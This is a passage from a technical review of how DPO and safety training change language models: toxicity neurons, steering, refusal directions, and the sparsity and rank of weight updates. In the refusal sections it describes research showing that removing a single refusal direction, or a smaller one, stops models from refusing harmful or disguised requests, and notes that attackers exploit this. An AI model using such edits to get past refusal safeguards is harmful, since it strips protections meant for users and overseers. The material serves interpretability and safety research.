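| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 / 0.241 / 0.335 | 63% | 1.94 / 2.69 / 2.72 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 / 0.245 / 0.260 | 94% | 4.61 / 5.15 / 5.52 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 / 0.191 / 0.350 | 50% | 1.76 / 2.01 / 2.23 |

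In every model, steering with a single vector reduces toxicity much more than intervening on the 256 toxic neurons, and in Gemma it matches patching all four groups. But DPO reduces toxicity more than steering in all four models, with slightly lower perplexity.

These shares depend on the strength of the steering, which Yang and colleagues limited to preserve language quality. Stronger steering raised the shares to 88% in GPT-2, 90% in Llama, 98% in Gemma and 59% in Mistral, but the models then predicted ordinary text much less well. Llama's log perplexity reached 3.53, making its perplexity about 2.3 times that of the DPO model. A fixed shift along the probe direction can therefore come close to DPO's toxicity score in three of the models, but it harms language quality more than DPO does.

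The shares also depend on the choice of vector. In Llama-2-7B, Lee and colleagues found that subtracting the probe achieved 47% of DPO's reduction, while subtracting one toxic neuron's value vector achieved 85%, with almost the same perplexity. A probe finds a direction that separates toxic from harmless comments. That direction may not be the best one for changing what the model writes, or the one in which DPO moves the hidden states. Yang and colleagues don't report the cosine between the probe and the mean shift, so we can't infer how many directions DPO uses from the gap between steering and DPO. Part of that gap may come from testing the wrong direction, or from adding the vector only at the last layer.

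The high shares also have a simple explanation. Subtracting a fixed vector so late in the model mostly penalizes certain tokens by a fixed amount, as in D-STEER's interpolation test. The tokens closest to these probes include many swear words, and a toxicity classifier is likely to give a lower score to text with less swearing. Gemma's 94% therefore shows that steering can nearly match DPO's toxicity score, but not that DPO reduces toxicity in the same way.

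### Spread over neurons, scored along one axis

Yang and colleagues provide little evidence about whether DPO moves hidden states along one direction, because their formula measures change along only one direction. Its dot product with w discards any part of a neuron's change that is perpendicular to the probe. Suppose one neuron's output changes by (−0.01, 0.03) and another's by (−0.01, −0.03), where the first number is the component along the probe. Both get a Δᵢ of 0.01. The perpendicular parts cancel here, but the formula would give the same result if they added up to a large shift.

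The calculation therefore can't distinguish an offset along one direction from a more complicated shift with the same component along the probe. It counts against claim (c) for toxic neurons and leaves claims (a) and (b) open. Lee and colleagues' plots give some support to (a) in GPT-2, and the steering results show that one direction can produce much of the change in toxicity.

Toxicity may also be an unusually favourable case for the single-direction account. PPLM used a toxicity probe to write the rejected continuations, so a single linear direction helped determine how the two responses in each pair differed. Helpful answers ranked by human preference are less likely to differ along one axis. The later study trained all its models on the same pairs, so including larger models doesn't remove this limitation.

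### Editing the activations

Yang and colleagues also tried to reproduce DPO's effect without training. They again sorted neurons by the direction of the value vector and the sign of the activation, but this time without checking whether DPO had reduced the neuron's contribution. They then selected a fraction of each group, usually the neurons most aligned with the probe, and changed their activations by 1%:

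- They multiplied the activations of TP and AN neurons by 0.99.
- They multiplied the activations of TN and AP neurons by 1.01.

Each of these edits lowers the neuron's contribution along the probe. When Yang and colleagues edited 55% of the neurons, toxicity fell to 0.203 in GPT-2, 0.241 in Llama, 0.216 in Gemma and 0.125 in Mistral, which is as low as with DPO or lower in every model. Log perplexity stayed close to the original or fell slightly, but F1 scores were lower than DPO's (0.196 compared with 0.221 in Llama, for example).

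The method touches hundreds of thousands of neurons, but its combined effect could still lie mostly along one direction. Suppose we edit 100,000 neurons that all write to the same point in the residual stream. Each has an activation of size 0.1 and a value vector of length 1 in a random direction. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, such a vector typically has a component of about 0.0125 along any given axis, positive or negative. The method chooses the sign of each edit so that these small components all add up:

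100,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.0125 = 1.25

If the perpendicular parts point in random directions, they mostly cancel, leaving about 0.3, and the total change has a cosine of 0.97 with the probe direction. Real value vectors aren't random, and the edits occur in many layers, so the actual cosine could differ.

The success of this method confirms that many small changes can reduce toxicity, but not that DPO makes those changes. The edits all push in the same direction, whereas DPO leaves nearly half of the neurons pushing the other way. The method also reduces toxicity more than DPO does and results in a different perplexity, which are further reasons to doubt that it reproduces DPO closely.

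The edit and last-layer probe steering use the same probe, but in Llama the edit gave lower toxicity (0.241 against 0.335) and much lower log perplexity (1.96 against 2.72). The location and size of an intervention therefore seem to matter, as well as its direction. Even if steering with a fixed vector at the last layer fails to match DPO, a one-direction intervention elsewhere in the model might still match it.

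Yang and colleagues also tried the method without a probe. For the toxicity direction, they subtracted the average embedding of five friendly words, such as "hello" and "thanks", from that of five swear words and insults. With 60% of neurons edited, toxicity was lower than after DPO in Gemma and Mistral and slightly higher in GPT-2 and Llama. Because this direction uses nothing that DPO learned, its success shows that the toxicity score is easy to lower and is therefore a weak test of whether an intervention has captured DPO's mechanism.

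### When toxicity has several directions

A single probe may combine several kinds of toxicity. To explore this, Yang and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to the value vectors of 128 toxic neurons in GPT-2. The first three axes corresponded roughly to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 75% of the model's value vectors pointed towards toxicity on at least one of these axes and away from it on another. After DPO, 74% of neurons had reduced their contribution on one axis and increased it on another.

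Yang and colleagues concluded that they couldn't sort neurons into coherent groups in this subspace. But both percentages are what chance would produce. If separate coin flips set a neuron's signs on the three axes, the signs would all agree a quarter of the time and be mixed three-quarters of the time. The mixed signs therefore suggest that most neurons have little systematic connection with any of the three kinds of toxicity, rather than a complicated division of labour between neurons. This fits the near-zero correlations with the single probe.

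*Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (Uppaal, He and colleagues, 2024) introduces ProFS, an editing method based on a toxic subspace. ProFS takes pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and subtracts one hidden state from the other in each pair, which should cancel the content the two sentences share. It then removes the direction of the average non-toxic hidden state and uses singular value decomposition to find the main directions that remain. These directions span the toxic subspace, and ProFS removes them from the MLP value vectors. For example, if the toxic subspace is spanned by the first two axes, a value vector of (0.6, 0.3, 0.2) becomes (0, 0, 0.2).

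Removing the average direction matters because it matches the leading singular direction of the raw differences, as Uppaal and colleagues found. In GPT-2, the tokens closest to this direction were punctuation and common words such as "the" and "and". After they removed it, the first two directions corresponded to toxic words and the next two to general topics. These differences compare pairs of sentences within one model, whereas D-STEER's compare one prompt before and after DPO. Even so, they show that the largest direction in a set of differences may not represent the concept the researcher is looking for.

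Uppaal and colleagues argue that ProFS resembles a denoised version of a single DPO step. Their theoretical argument uses a simple logistic model in place of the full network. ProFS removes noise by using singular value decomposition to keep only the strongest directions in the differences. The analogy suggests that a first DPO step on toxicity data contains a low-dimensional signal, but it covers only that one step. The two methods also change the weights differently. ProFS removes toxic components from the value vectors, whereas Lee and colleagues found that DPO left the toxic value vectors almost unchanged.

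ProFS and DPO also respond differently to mislabelled preference pairs. ProFS finds the axes along which toxic and harmless text differ and removes them. Swapping the toxic and non-toxic sentences in a pair reverses the sign of their difference, but singular value decomposition finds the same directions whatever the signs. Mislabelled pairs therefore leave the subspace unchanged, apart from a small effect on the average that ProFS removes first. DPO has to learn which end of each axis the judge prefers, so a swapped pair pushes the model the wrong way. This may help explain why Uppaal and colleagues found ProFS more robust than DPO to noisy labels.

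The next test of the single-direction account would be to measure how far DPO moves each prompt's hidden state along the swearing, insult and sexual axes separately. If the three movements kept the same proportions across prompts, one direction would describe them all. If prompts that provoke insults moved mainly along the insult axis and prompts that provoke sexual content mainly along the sexual axis, describing the change would take at least two directions, even though a single probe could register both movements as a fall in toxicity.

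## Training a model to refuse: one dominant direction and several smaller ones

A model that learns to refuse has to decline harmful requests and still answer harmless ones, including some that look similar. It therefore can't make much the same change on every prompt, as a model that learns to be less toxic can. Pan and colleagues studied how refusal training shifts the hidden states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They found one dominant direction that predicts refusal and several smaller ones that respond to features such as role-play. This result and the nearly parallel shifts in D-STEER could both be correct, though they seem to conflict, because the two studies calculated different quantities.

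### Training by DPO and by labels

Pan and colleagues trained on 1,300 harmful requests and 1,300 harmless ones. Some of the harmful requests were disguised, for example as part of a fictional scenario. For DPO, the preferred response to each harmful request was a refusal, and the rejected response was a compliant answer. For harmless requests, they swapped the two. They set β to 0.1 and went through the data once in batches of 24, which takes about 108 steps.

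They trained a second model with supervised safety fine-tuning. The main text describes this as teaching the model to refuse, but according to the appendix, the model learned to label each request as safe or unsafe.

Training cut the average harmfulness score on disguised requests from 0.65 to 0.05 and raised refusal accuracy to 90%. The paper doesn't say which of the two models these figures describe. In separate results in the appendix, DPO reduced harmfulness more slowly than supervised training. For the kind of disguise with the highest score before training (0.74), ten examples of each kind lowered the score to 0.14 with supervised training and 0.42 with DPO. After 160 examples, it was zero with both.

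### What the fitted map measures

At each layer, Pan and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the first generated token, before and after training. They then looked for the matrix W and the constant vector b that best predict the new state from the old state x:

state after training ≈ Wx + b

Subtracting x from both sides gives the shift:

shift ≈ (W − I)x + b

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves x unchanged. The vector b is the same for every prompt, while (W − I)x depends on the prompt. Pan and colleagues applied singular value decomposition only to W − I, so the directions they found don't include b.

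Each singular value σ of W − I has an input vector p and an output vector q, both of length 1. Together they shift a state x by σ(p · x) along q. With σ = 2, p = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), the state (3, 0) shifts by (0, 6). Pan and colleagues use the input vectors as their directions. In this example, the change depends on a state's first coordinate, so they would report the first axis, whereas the mean shift would lie along the second.

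The singular values also don't measure how much the hidden states vary. A large σ has little effect if p · x is close to zero for every real prompt. The effective rank of W − I can therefore differ from that of the shifts, even when b is zero.

A hidden state in this model has 4,096 numbers, but the training set provides at most 2,600 states per layer, so many different maps fit the shifts exactly, and their singular values can differ. Pan and colleagues don't explain how they chose among these maps, so comparing models that they fitted in the same way is safer than relying on any particular rank.

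### A few large singular values and a long tail

In both models, a few singular values account for most of the total and the rest form a long tail. In the supervised model, the effective rank of W − I is 1 throughout the first ten layers, peaks around layer 20 and falls back to 1 at the last layer. In the DPO model, it keeps rising up to the last layer. (An effective rank of 1 in the early layers may describe a very small change, because the measure ignores size.)

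Pan and colleagues suggest that the two models differ at the last layer because DPO's pairs lead to more varied outputs. This is plausible given the training targets. The supervised model is trained to output one of two labels, so its final states can separate along a single line, the difference between the labels' output embeddings. The DPO model is trained to begin many different refusals and answers.

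Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, makes a similar connection between the opening words of refusals and the geometry of hidden states. He uses the stable rank, which is the total squared length of a set of vectors divided by the part along their leading direction. If we represent the first token of each refusal as a vector with a 1 for that token and 0 for every other, the stable rank of these vectors is

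1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

It is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 4 if four openings are equally common. The gradients on the final hidden states tend to be similarly concentrated, though the model's existing predictions and the output embeddings can distort this pattern. In experiments with OLMo-2 1B, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in both the gradients and the changes to hidden states.

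Labunets analysed supervised training, and the formula doesn't apply exactly to DPO because DPO's gradient also depends on how the rejected responses begin. But his results suggest that the difference at the last layer may come more from the responses in the training data than from the DPO loss. Supervised training on the same refusals and answers that the DPO model learned to prefer would show which explanation is right.

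### What the directions respond to

Pan and colleagues tested whether the dominant direction predicts refusal by using it as the weight vector of a linear classifier. In later layers, this classifier was about as accurate as a trained probe. Some smaller directions in the supervised model also predicted refusal well, even though they were almost perpendicular to the probe. However, the researchers picked the most accurate of the first hundred directions at each layer, which made a high score more likely to occur by chance.

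They then traced the directions back to words in the prompt. Their method divides the squared length of a hidden state along a direction among the input tokens, according to how much each contributed. At layer 14, the dominant direction responded mainly to harmful subjects. The second responded to words such as "imagine", "fictional" and "hypothetical", and tended to reduce the dominant direction at layer 25. The fifth responded to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. The paper illustrates these findings with a single handcrafted prompt, so these descriptions of the directions are provisional.

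Removing a direction from the hidden states gives stronger evidence. When Pan and colleagues removed the sixth direction at layer 14, the model stopped refusing requests disguised in one way but still refused the others. When they removed the dominant direction at layer 25, it stopped refusing altogether. A small direction can therefore control one learned behaviour, and someone who looked only at the largest singular value would miss it.

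They also removed most of the smaller directions together and left the dominant one in place. Refusals became rarer, even though the states' projections onto the dominant direction moved further from those of harmless requests. Either the projection doesn't determine refusal on its own, or removing so many directions pushed the states outside their normal range.

All of these removal tests use the supervised model. The word labels probably come from it too, because they refer to the same numbered directions. For the DPO model, Pan and colleagues show that W − I has several sizable singular values, but not that any particular small direction affects the model's behaviour. DPO also raised perplexity on answers to ordinary instructions from 7.10 to 8.42, while supervised training lowered it to 6.59. The increase fits poorly with claim (d), that the rest of the representation stays as it was.

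The paper's proof that every direction in the fitted space helps the training objective doesn't hold, so some of the long tail may be noise. The paper argues that a fully trained model can't contain a useless direction, since removing it would leave the objective unchanged. But an unchanged objective is consistent with the model being fully trained.

### How both results can hold

Suppose the original hidden state has three features, each +1 or −1: whether the request is harmful, whether it has a fictional framing and whether it involves role-play. All eight combinations are equally common. DPO adds the same vector b to every state, which shifts it by 24 units along a fourth axis. Through W − I, DPO also shifts each state by 2 units along the harmfulness axis and 1 unit along each of the other two, with the same sign as the feature on that axis. A harmful, fictional request without role-play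 therefore shifts by (24, 2, 1, −1), where the first number is the shift along the fourth axis.

The shifts and the map give these results:

| | Shifts, including b | W − I |
|---|---|---|
| Relative singular values | 24, 2, 1, 1 | 2, 1, 1 |
| Share of the leading direction | 99% | 67% |
| Effective rank at 95% | 1 | 3 |

Each shift has a cosine of 0.995 with the mean shift, so someone measuring the shifts would report one direction. Someone measuring W − I would report a dominant direction and two smaller ones. If the choice between refusing and answering depends on the harmfulness axis, the large common shift doesn't affect which requests the model refuses.

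In practice, b and W − I don't separate perfectly. The mean shift equals b plus (W − I) times the average hidden state, and hidden states often share a large component. If every state has 10 units along some axis, and W − I turns each of those units into 2 units of shift, every prompt moves by the same 20 units even though b is zero. A large singular value can therefore come from a constant offset. Such an offset can't fully explain the dominant direction in the refusal study, because that direction distinguishes requests the model refuses from those it answers. Subtracting the average hidden state before fitting the map would make b equal to the mean shift. Pan and colleagues don't report the size of b or the cosines between individual shifts, so we can't tell how large the common shift was in their DPO model.

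The studies also differ in almost every other respect:

| | D-STEER | Refusal study |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Pretrained Llama-2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
| Training data | General assistant conversations | Harmful and harmless requests |
| β | 1 | 0.1 |
| Token position | Not reported | First generated token |
| Main measurement | Shifts at the final layer | W − I at each layer |

The training data may matter most. In the refusal study, the preferred response is a refusal for harmful requests and an answer for harmless ones. An offset that makes refusal more likely everywhere would lower the loss on the harmful requests and raise it on the harmless ones. Preference pairs from general assistant conversations conflict less in this way, so a shared offset can lower the loss on more of them.

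The starting model matters too. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct already answers like an assistant, so it needed less of a change common to all prompts than a pretrained model would. It also refused 98.2% of harmful prompts in a test reported in *Turning the Spell Around* (Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025). Much of the training in the refusal study must therefore have taught it to recognise disguised requests, which requires changes that depend on the prompt.

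Even models that behave alike can respond differently to DPO. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model, each trained on different data in the last part of pretraining. All six refused harmful requests at similar rates after supervised fine-tuning, but their refusal rates diverged after the same DPO recipe. The comparison uses one DPO run per version, so random variation between runs may account for some of the divergence.

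### A change that acts mainly on unsafe inputs

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) used a small transformer and artificial data to examine whether safety training affects safe and unsafe inputs differently. Each input combined an operation with a string of symbols to perform it on, and only certain combinations counted as unsafe. This imitates requests in ordinary language, where "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and "describe the history of bombs" are not. The model had to carry out the safe tasks and output a null token for the unsafe ones. They compared DPO, supervised safety training and a form of unlearning, which also makes the unwanted responses less likely.

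All three methods separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters. DPO and unlearning separated them further than supervised training did. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues subtracted the original weights of an MLP's first matrix from the trained ones. They then multiplied this difference by the MLP's input to measure how much training had added to the neurons' inputs. The added amount was large for unsafe inputs and close to zero for safe ones, and the contrast was clearer with DPO than with supervised training.

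In this setting, DPO doesn't add the same vector to every state, so the strict version of claim (a) fails. The loose version could still hold if the multiple is close to zero for safe inputs. The model would have to combine the operation with the symbols to set that multiple.

Jain and colleagues also found that one direction came to account for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe activations, compared with 12% among safe ones. These figures describe the trained model's activations, not how training changed them. The task encourages this concentration because every unsafe input has the same correct output. Jain and colleagues found similar clusters in Llama models, but there they compared released pretrained models with chat versions whose training included more than DPO.

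Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, found a related pattern in the gradients of Llama-2-7B-Chat during supervised safety training. The gradients from harmful requests were similar to each other and occupied few dimensions, while those from harmless requests were more spread out. This may be because refusing is much the same task whatever the request, while different requests need different answers. Chen and colleagues argue that the gradients from harmful requests also push the model towards refusing harmless ones that merely sound risky, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

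### The refusal direction in a finished model

Many discussions of refusal start from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), in which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 finished chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they subtracted the average hidden state on harmless requests from the average on harmful requests. Removing the resulting direction from the hidden states sharply reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the models refuse harmless ones. Several later studies also found that attackers can exploit refusal's dependence on a single direction.

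The method worked both on models aligned with preference methods (Llama and Gemma) and on models aligned by fine-tuning (Qwen and Yi). A single direction that controls refusal is therefore not specific to DPO or to preference training in general.

Arditi and colleagues compared different prompts within one model. The shifts in D-STEER compare different models on the same prompt. The two are related as follows:

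refusal direction after DPO − refusal direction before DPO = mean shift on harmful requests − mean shift on harmless requests

Suppose the average state before DPO is (4, 0) on harmful requests and (0, 0) on harmless ones. The refusal direction is the difference between them, (4, 0). If DPO adds (0, 3) to every state, the refusal direction stays at (4, 0), perpendicular to the change. If DPO adds (0, 3) only on harmful requests, the direction becomes (4, 3), and its larger component, the 4, was there before DPO. A constant offset cancels out of the refusal direction because it shifts both averages equally, so experiments that remove or add this direction can't test for an offset like the one in D-STEER.

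Training on refusals may help create the refusal direction. In an instruction-tuned OLMo-2 1B, Labunets found that supervised training steps on the first tokens of refusals change the hidden states in ways that partly match this direction. Du and colleagues found that refusal directions from post-trained models also work in the base models, but the base models' own directions work poorly in the post-trained models. The base models may already have had a way to turn the post-trained direction into a refusal, and later training may have taught them when to use it.

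The training method also affects the refusal direction. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning, supervised fine-tuning with written reasoning, and ORPO, a preference method that has no reference model. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other two methods. In Gemma-2-9B, the directions from ordinary supervised fine-tuning and ORPO were still similar, with a cosine of about 0.8 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late layers. The comparison doesn't include DPO.

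### More than one direction can control refusal

One direction can be enough to strengthen refusal. Abu Shairah and colleagues calculated a direction the same way Arditi and colleagues did and wrote it into the weights of several chat models without further training. The refusal rate on harmful prompts rose from 98.2% to 99.1% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 81.3% to 99.5% in Yi-6B-Chat. Compliance with harmless prompts stayed at 99.6% in the Llama model and fell from 99.6% to 97.7% in Yi. The edit works without DPO, so its success is weak evidence of how DPO changes a model.

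Other directions can have similar effects. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent to search trained models for directions that increase refusal when added and reduce it when removed. In every model they tested, they found sets of up to five perpendicular directions whose combinations also had these effects, as long as no direction was multiplied by a negative number. They call all the combinations from one set a cone. Cones built from more directions contained more combinations with weak effects.

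The model may not normally use all five directions that can control refusal, so Wollschläger and colleagues looked for directions that work independently. In Gemma 2 2B, removing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers. They then required that removing either direction leave the other's cosine with the hidden states unchanged at every layer, and still found several directions that affected refusal. Removing more of these together had a larger effect, which suggests that they don't all act through the same mechanism. However, all the searches used the same target responses, which may have limited how different the directions could be.

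Given these results, an effective rank of 5 could describe five mechanisms or one mechanism that uses five directions. The singular directions of W − I are perpendicular by construction, but later layers can connect them.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared directions for 11 kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including responses to harmful requests, incomplete questions and requests for things the model can't do. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between the directions were typically between 0.4 and 0.6, yet adding any of them had nearly the same effect on refusal rates. Refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model refused, for instance whether it cited a policy or asked for missing details.

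Removing directions revealed more differences between them than adding them did. When Joad and colleagues removed the direction for harmful requests, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the model still declined about 30 to 50% of incomplete or unsupported requests. Removing a direction derived from a mixture of all 11 kinds suppressed refusals much more broadly. If a test only added directions and counted refusals, all 11 would look interchangeable. The smaller directions that DPO produces could likewise affect the kind of refusal a model gives, or the kinds of request it refuses, without changing its overall refusal rate.

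## What changes in the weights

DPO acts on a model only through its weights, which are easy to compare because several developers have released models from before and after DPO. In these comparisons, DPO appears to leave most weights exactly as they were, yet the changes it does make appear to span nearly every available direction. These two findings seem hard to reconcile. Both depend partly on how computers store weights, and neither shows whether hidden states shift along a single direction.

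### Most stored weights stay the same

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after preference training or reinforcement learning. The paper counted a weight as unchanged if its two values differed by no more than 0.00001. By this count, DPO left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged in the models it checked.

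DPO changed about 1.5 billion weights in the smaller model and 3.4 billion in the larger one. The proportion of changed weights is similar in nearly every weight matrix. The only exception is the layer normalisation, whose learned constants hardly changed. These results count against any version of claim (c) in which DPO changes only a few layers or components.

DPO doesn't always leave most weights unchanged. In Zephyr-7B-beta, the unchanged share was only 6.8% according to the paper's text, or 7.7% according to one of its tables. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute this low share to the training data. They argue that a model needs less change the closer its training responses are to what it would already write. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to imitate a filtered selection of its own answers, about 90% of its weights stayed the same. That was supervised training, so large numbers of unchanged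 weights aren't specific to preference methods.

The Zephyr comparison is weaker evidence, because Zephyr and Tülu 3 differ in much more than their data. Mukherjee and colleagues also don't name the checkpoint they compared Zephyr with, so the figure might include changes from supervised training. Their own runs suggest training settings matter too. When they applied DPO to the Tülu 3 8B model in batches of 32, only 63.3% of the weights stayed the same.

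### Rounding hides small changes

Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two to three significant decimal digits. Near 0.01, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.00006 apart, so a weight stored as 0.01 keeps that value unless training moves it by about 0.00003. In their own DPO experiment, Mukherjee and colleagues used a peak learning rate of 0.0000005. Adam, the usual optimiser, typically moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, so the weight would have to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before its stored value changed.

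The tolerance of 0.00001 matters less than this rounding. With a tolerance a thousand times smaller, 76.0% of the weights in the 8B model and 87.6% in the 70B model still count as unchanged. But a fixed tolerance treats large and small weights differently, as Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Path Not Taken*. It counts 0.000001 and 0.000002 as equal, although one is twice the other and they are about 134 bfloat16 steps apart. Zhu and colleagues instead checked whether the stored values were identical, and found that between 36% and 92% of the weights hadn't changed in models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. When they raised the learning rate, most of this sparsity disappeared.

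In *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, Altaf (2026) found that DPO changed practically every weight in a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. The DPO runs kept the weights in a 32-bit format, and no more than about 0.001% of them stayed the same in any run. In an earlier round of fine-tuning runs, which kept the weights in the less precise bfloat16 format, between 77% and 98% of them never changed.

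Studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning have traced the sparsity to the same cause. Mukherjee and colleagues had inferred from one reinforcement learning run that about 70% of the weights went untouched throughout training. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured the gradients directly. About 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient at each step, but about 99% had the same bfloat16 value after it. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also finds that the sparsity appears when the software converts the weights to bfloat16. Miahi and Belilovsky cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training entirely in 32-bit precision removed the sparsity.

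Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding can't be the whole explanation, because their training software accumulates small changes in 32-bit precision. They think the pretrained model also influences which weights training changes. Separate runs from the same model changed overlapping sets of weights. The overlap fell to the level expected by chance in layers whose coordinates they had rotated before training, although the rotation didn't alter what those layers computed.

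Rounding could also produce this result. Small weights need less movement to reach a new bfloat16 value, so separate runs tend to change the same small weights. Rotating a layer's coordinates changes which of its weights are small. The same objection applies to two DPO runs by Mukherjee and colleagues that differed only in their random seed. About 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance if every weight were equally likely to change.

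### Training only the weights that changed

Mukherjee and colleagues also tested whether DPO works when it updates only the weights it would normally change. They trained all the weights of the Tülu 3 8B model, then returned to the starting model and repeated the training with the same data and settings, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The second model averaged 41.9% on five reasoning and knowledge tests, slightly above the first model's 40.3%. Between the two models, 94.0% of the weights matched to within 0.00001, and all of them matched to within 0.0001.

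Much of this agreement was guaranteed because the second run froze exactly those weights that the first run had left at their original values. If the first run resembled the released 8B model, the frozen weights make up about 80% of the total. Of the remaining 20%, roughly 70% matched.

The perfect agreement at 0.0001 is even less informative. The learning rate averaged about half its peak, so a weight would need to move in the same direction for around 400 steps to change by 0.0001. At this tolerance, the starting model may also agree with the DPO model on nearly every weight, but Mukherjee and colleagues don't report that comparison.

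The experiment shows that DPO can reach similar test scores with most weights frozen. To show that DPO needs these particular weights, a researcher would have to train a random set of the same size and find that it does worse. Zhu and colleagues tried a similar control in reinforcement learning. Among the runs that trained only some of the weights, the one that trained mainly small weights and weights outside the matrix's leading singular directions stayed closest to full training. The choice of weights may therefore matter, at least for reasoning tasks.

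### What "full rank" counts

The update to a weight matrix is the matrix after training minus the matrix before training, and the update's rank is its number of nonzero singular values. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the DPO updates in the Tülu 3 8B model had, on average, 99.8% of the maximum possible rank. They conclude that DPO changes a small share of the weights but that these changes span almost the whole space each matrix can represent.

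However, rank counts every direction equally, no matter how small its singular value. An update with one singular value of 10 and 4,095 singular values of 0.01 has full rank, but its leading direction accounts for 99.6% of its total squared size. A sparse update can also have full rank. For example, changing exactly one weight in each row and column of a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix gives a full-rank update, even though it changes only 0.02% of the weights.

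Rounding can raise the rank further. Suppose a computer stores weights as whole numbers, and training changes four of them by these amounts:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Row 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The second row is 1.5 times the first, so this update has rank 1. After rounding, the stored changes are (0, 1) in the first row and (1, 1) in the second. Rounding alone has raised the rank to 2, the maximum, and made the update look sparse, because one of the four weights appears unchanged.

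Rounding may have a similar effect in released models. In the DPO stage of OLMo 2 1B, Altaf found that 39% of the stored weights were identical before and after. Only 13% of the update's singular values were larger than simulated rounding errors could produce. The update was less than half a percent of the size of the weights, which is consistent with the toxicity studies, where the value vectors barely changed. Mukherjee and colleagues don't report the sizes of the singular values in Tülu 3, so rounding may have contributed to its 99.8% figure too.

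### The spectrum of a DPO update

Altaf's own DPO runs avoid the rounding problem by keeping the weights in 32-bit precision. Altaf trained the Qwen model on 10,000 preference pairs from UltraFeedback, with β set to 0.1. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected responses in a random half of them, which left no consistent preference to learn. Altaf compared the weight updates from both runs with random matrices of the same shapes. The first three rows below show percentages of the maximum possible rank.

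| Measure | DPO | DPO with half the labels swapped | Random matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular values at least 1% as large as the largest | 96.6% | 96.7% | 99.6% |
| Effective rank at a 90% threshold | 53.6% | 53.7% | 71.6% |
| Stable rank | 5.3% | 5.5% | 43.6% |
| Share of squared size in the leading direction | 5.8% | 5.7% | 0.6% |

By the first measure, the DPO update looks almost random, but its stable rank is about one-eighth that of a random matrix. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and the weak ones together make up most of its squared size. The leading direction is about ten times as prominent as in a random matrix, but on average more than 94% of the update lies outside it.

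Learning the preferences made almost no difference to these figures. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred response 65% of the time, and a second run with a different seed did so 74% of the time. The control scored 51%, close to chance. The leading directions were also about as similar between DPO and the control as between the two DPO runs. On a scale where 1 means the leading 16 directions span the same space, the overlaps were 0.27 and 0.28, compared with 0.02 to 0.04 for random directions.

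This is the swapped-label control that D-STEER lacks, applied to weights instead of hidden states. It suggests that the strongest directions in a DPO update come mostly from the text and the network, and only slightly from the judge's preferences. But the preference training was weak, with an average training loss of 0.69, about where DPO starts. The control also kept the correct labels on half of its pairs. The update might look different in a model that had learned its preferences more thoroughly.

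Another approach is to compare the singular values of the whole weight matrix before and after training. Zhu and colleagues did this for a DPO version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found that the values were nearly identical. However, a small update can barely change the singular values, even if it changes the model's behaviour a lot. Altaf added random updates to Qwen3-0.6B that were as large as the ones from its actual post-training. An effective-rank measure of the weight matrices changed by only about 0.5%, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K math problems fell from 59.5% to about 5%.

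### Which singular directions affect behaviour

A few directions could still produce most of an update's effect. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, tested this for reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. They kept only the leading singular direction of each matrix's update, scaled it up to the size of the full update, and added it to the original model. On average, the resulting model had about 99% of the fully trained model's reasoning performance. Supervised fine-tuning needed many more directions. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for one robot-control model: four directions per matrix retained nearly all of the gain from training certain modules. When the researchers removed those four and kept the rest, performance fell below the original model's on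 five of six benchmarks.

An update can therefore have nearly full rank and still depend on a few directions for its effect. These results may not apply to DPO, because Altaf's control suggests that the leading directions of a DPO update may have little to do with preferences. A researcher could test this by adding only the leading directions of a DPO update to the original model, then only the remaining ones, and measuring how often each version favours the preferred response.

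Even if DPO changed each weight matrix along only one direction, the model as a whole would change along hundreds of directions, because a transformer has hundreds of weight matrices and each would have its own.

### Parallel shifts from a full-rank change

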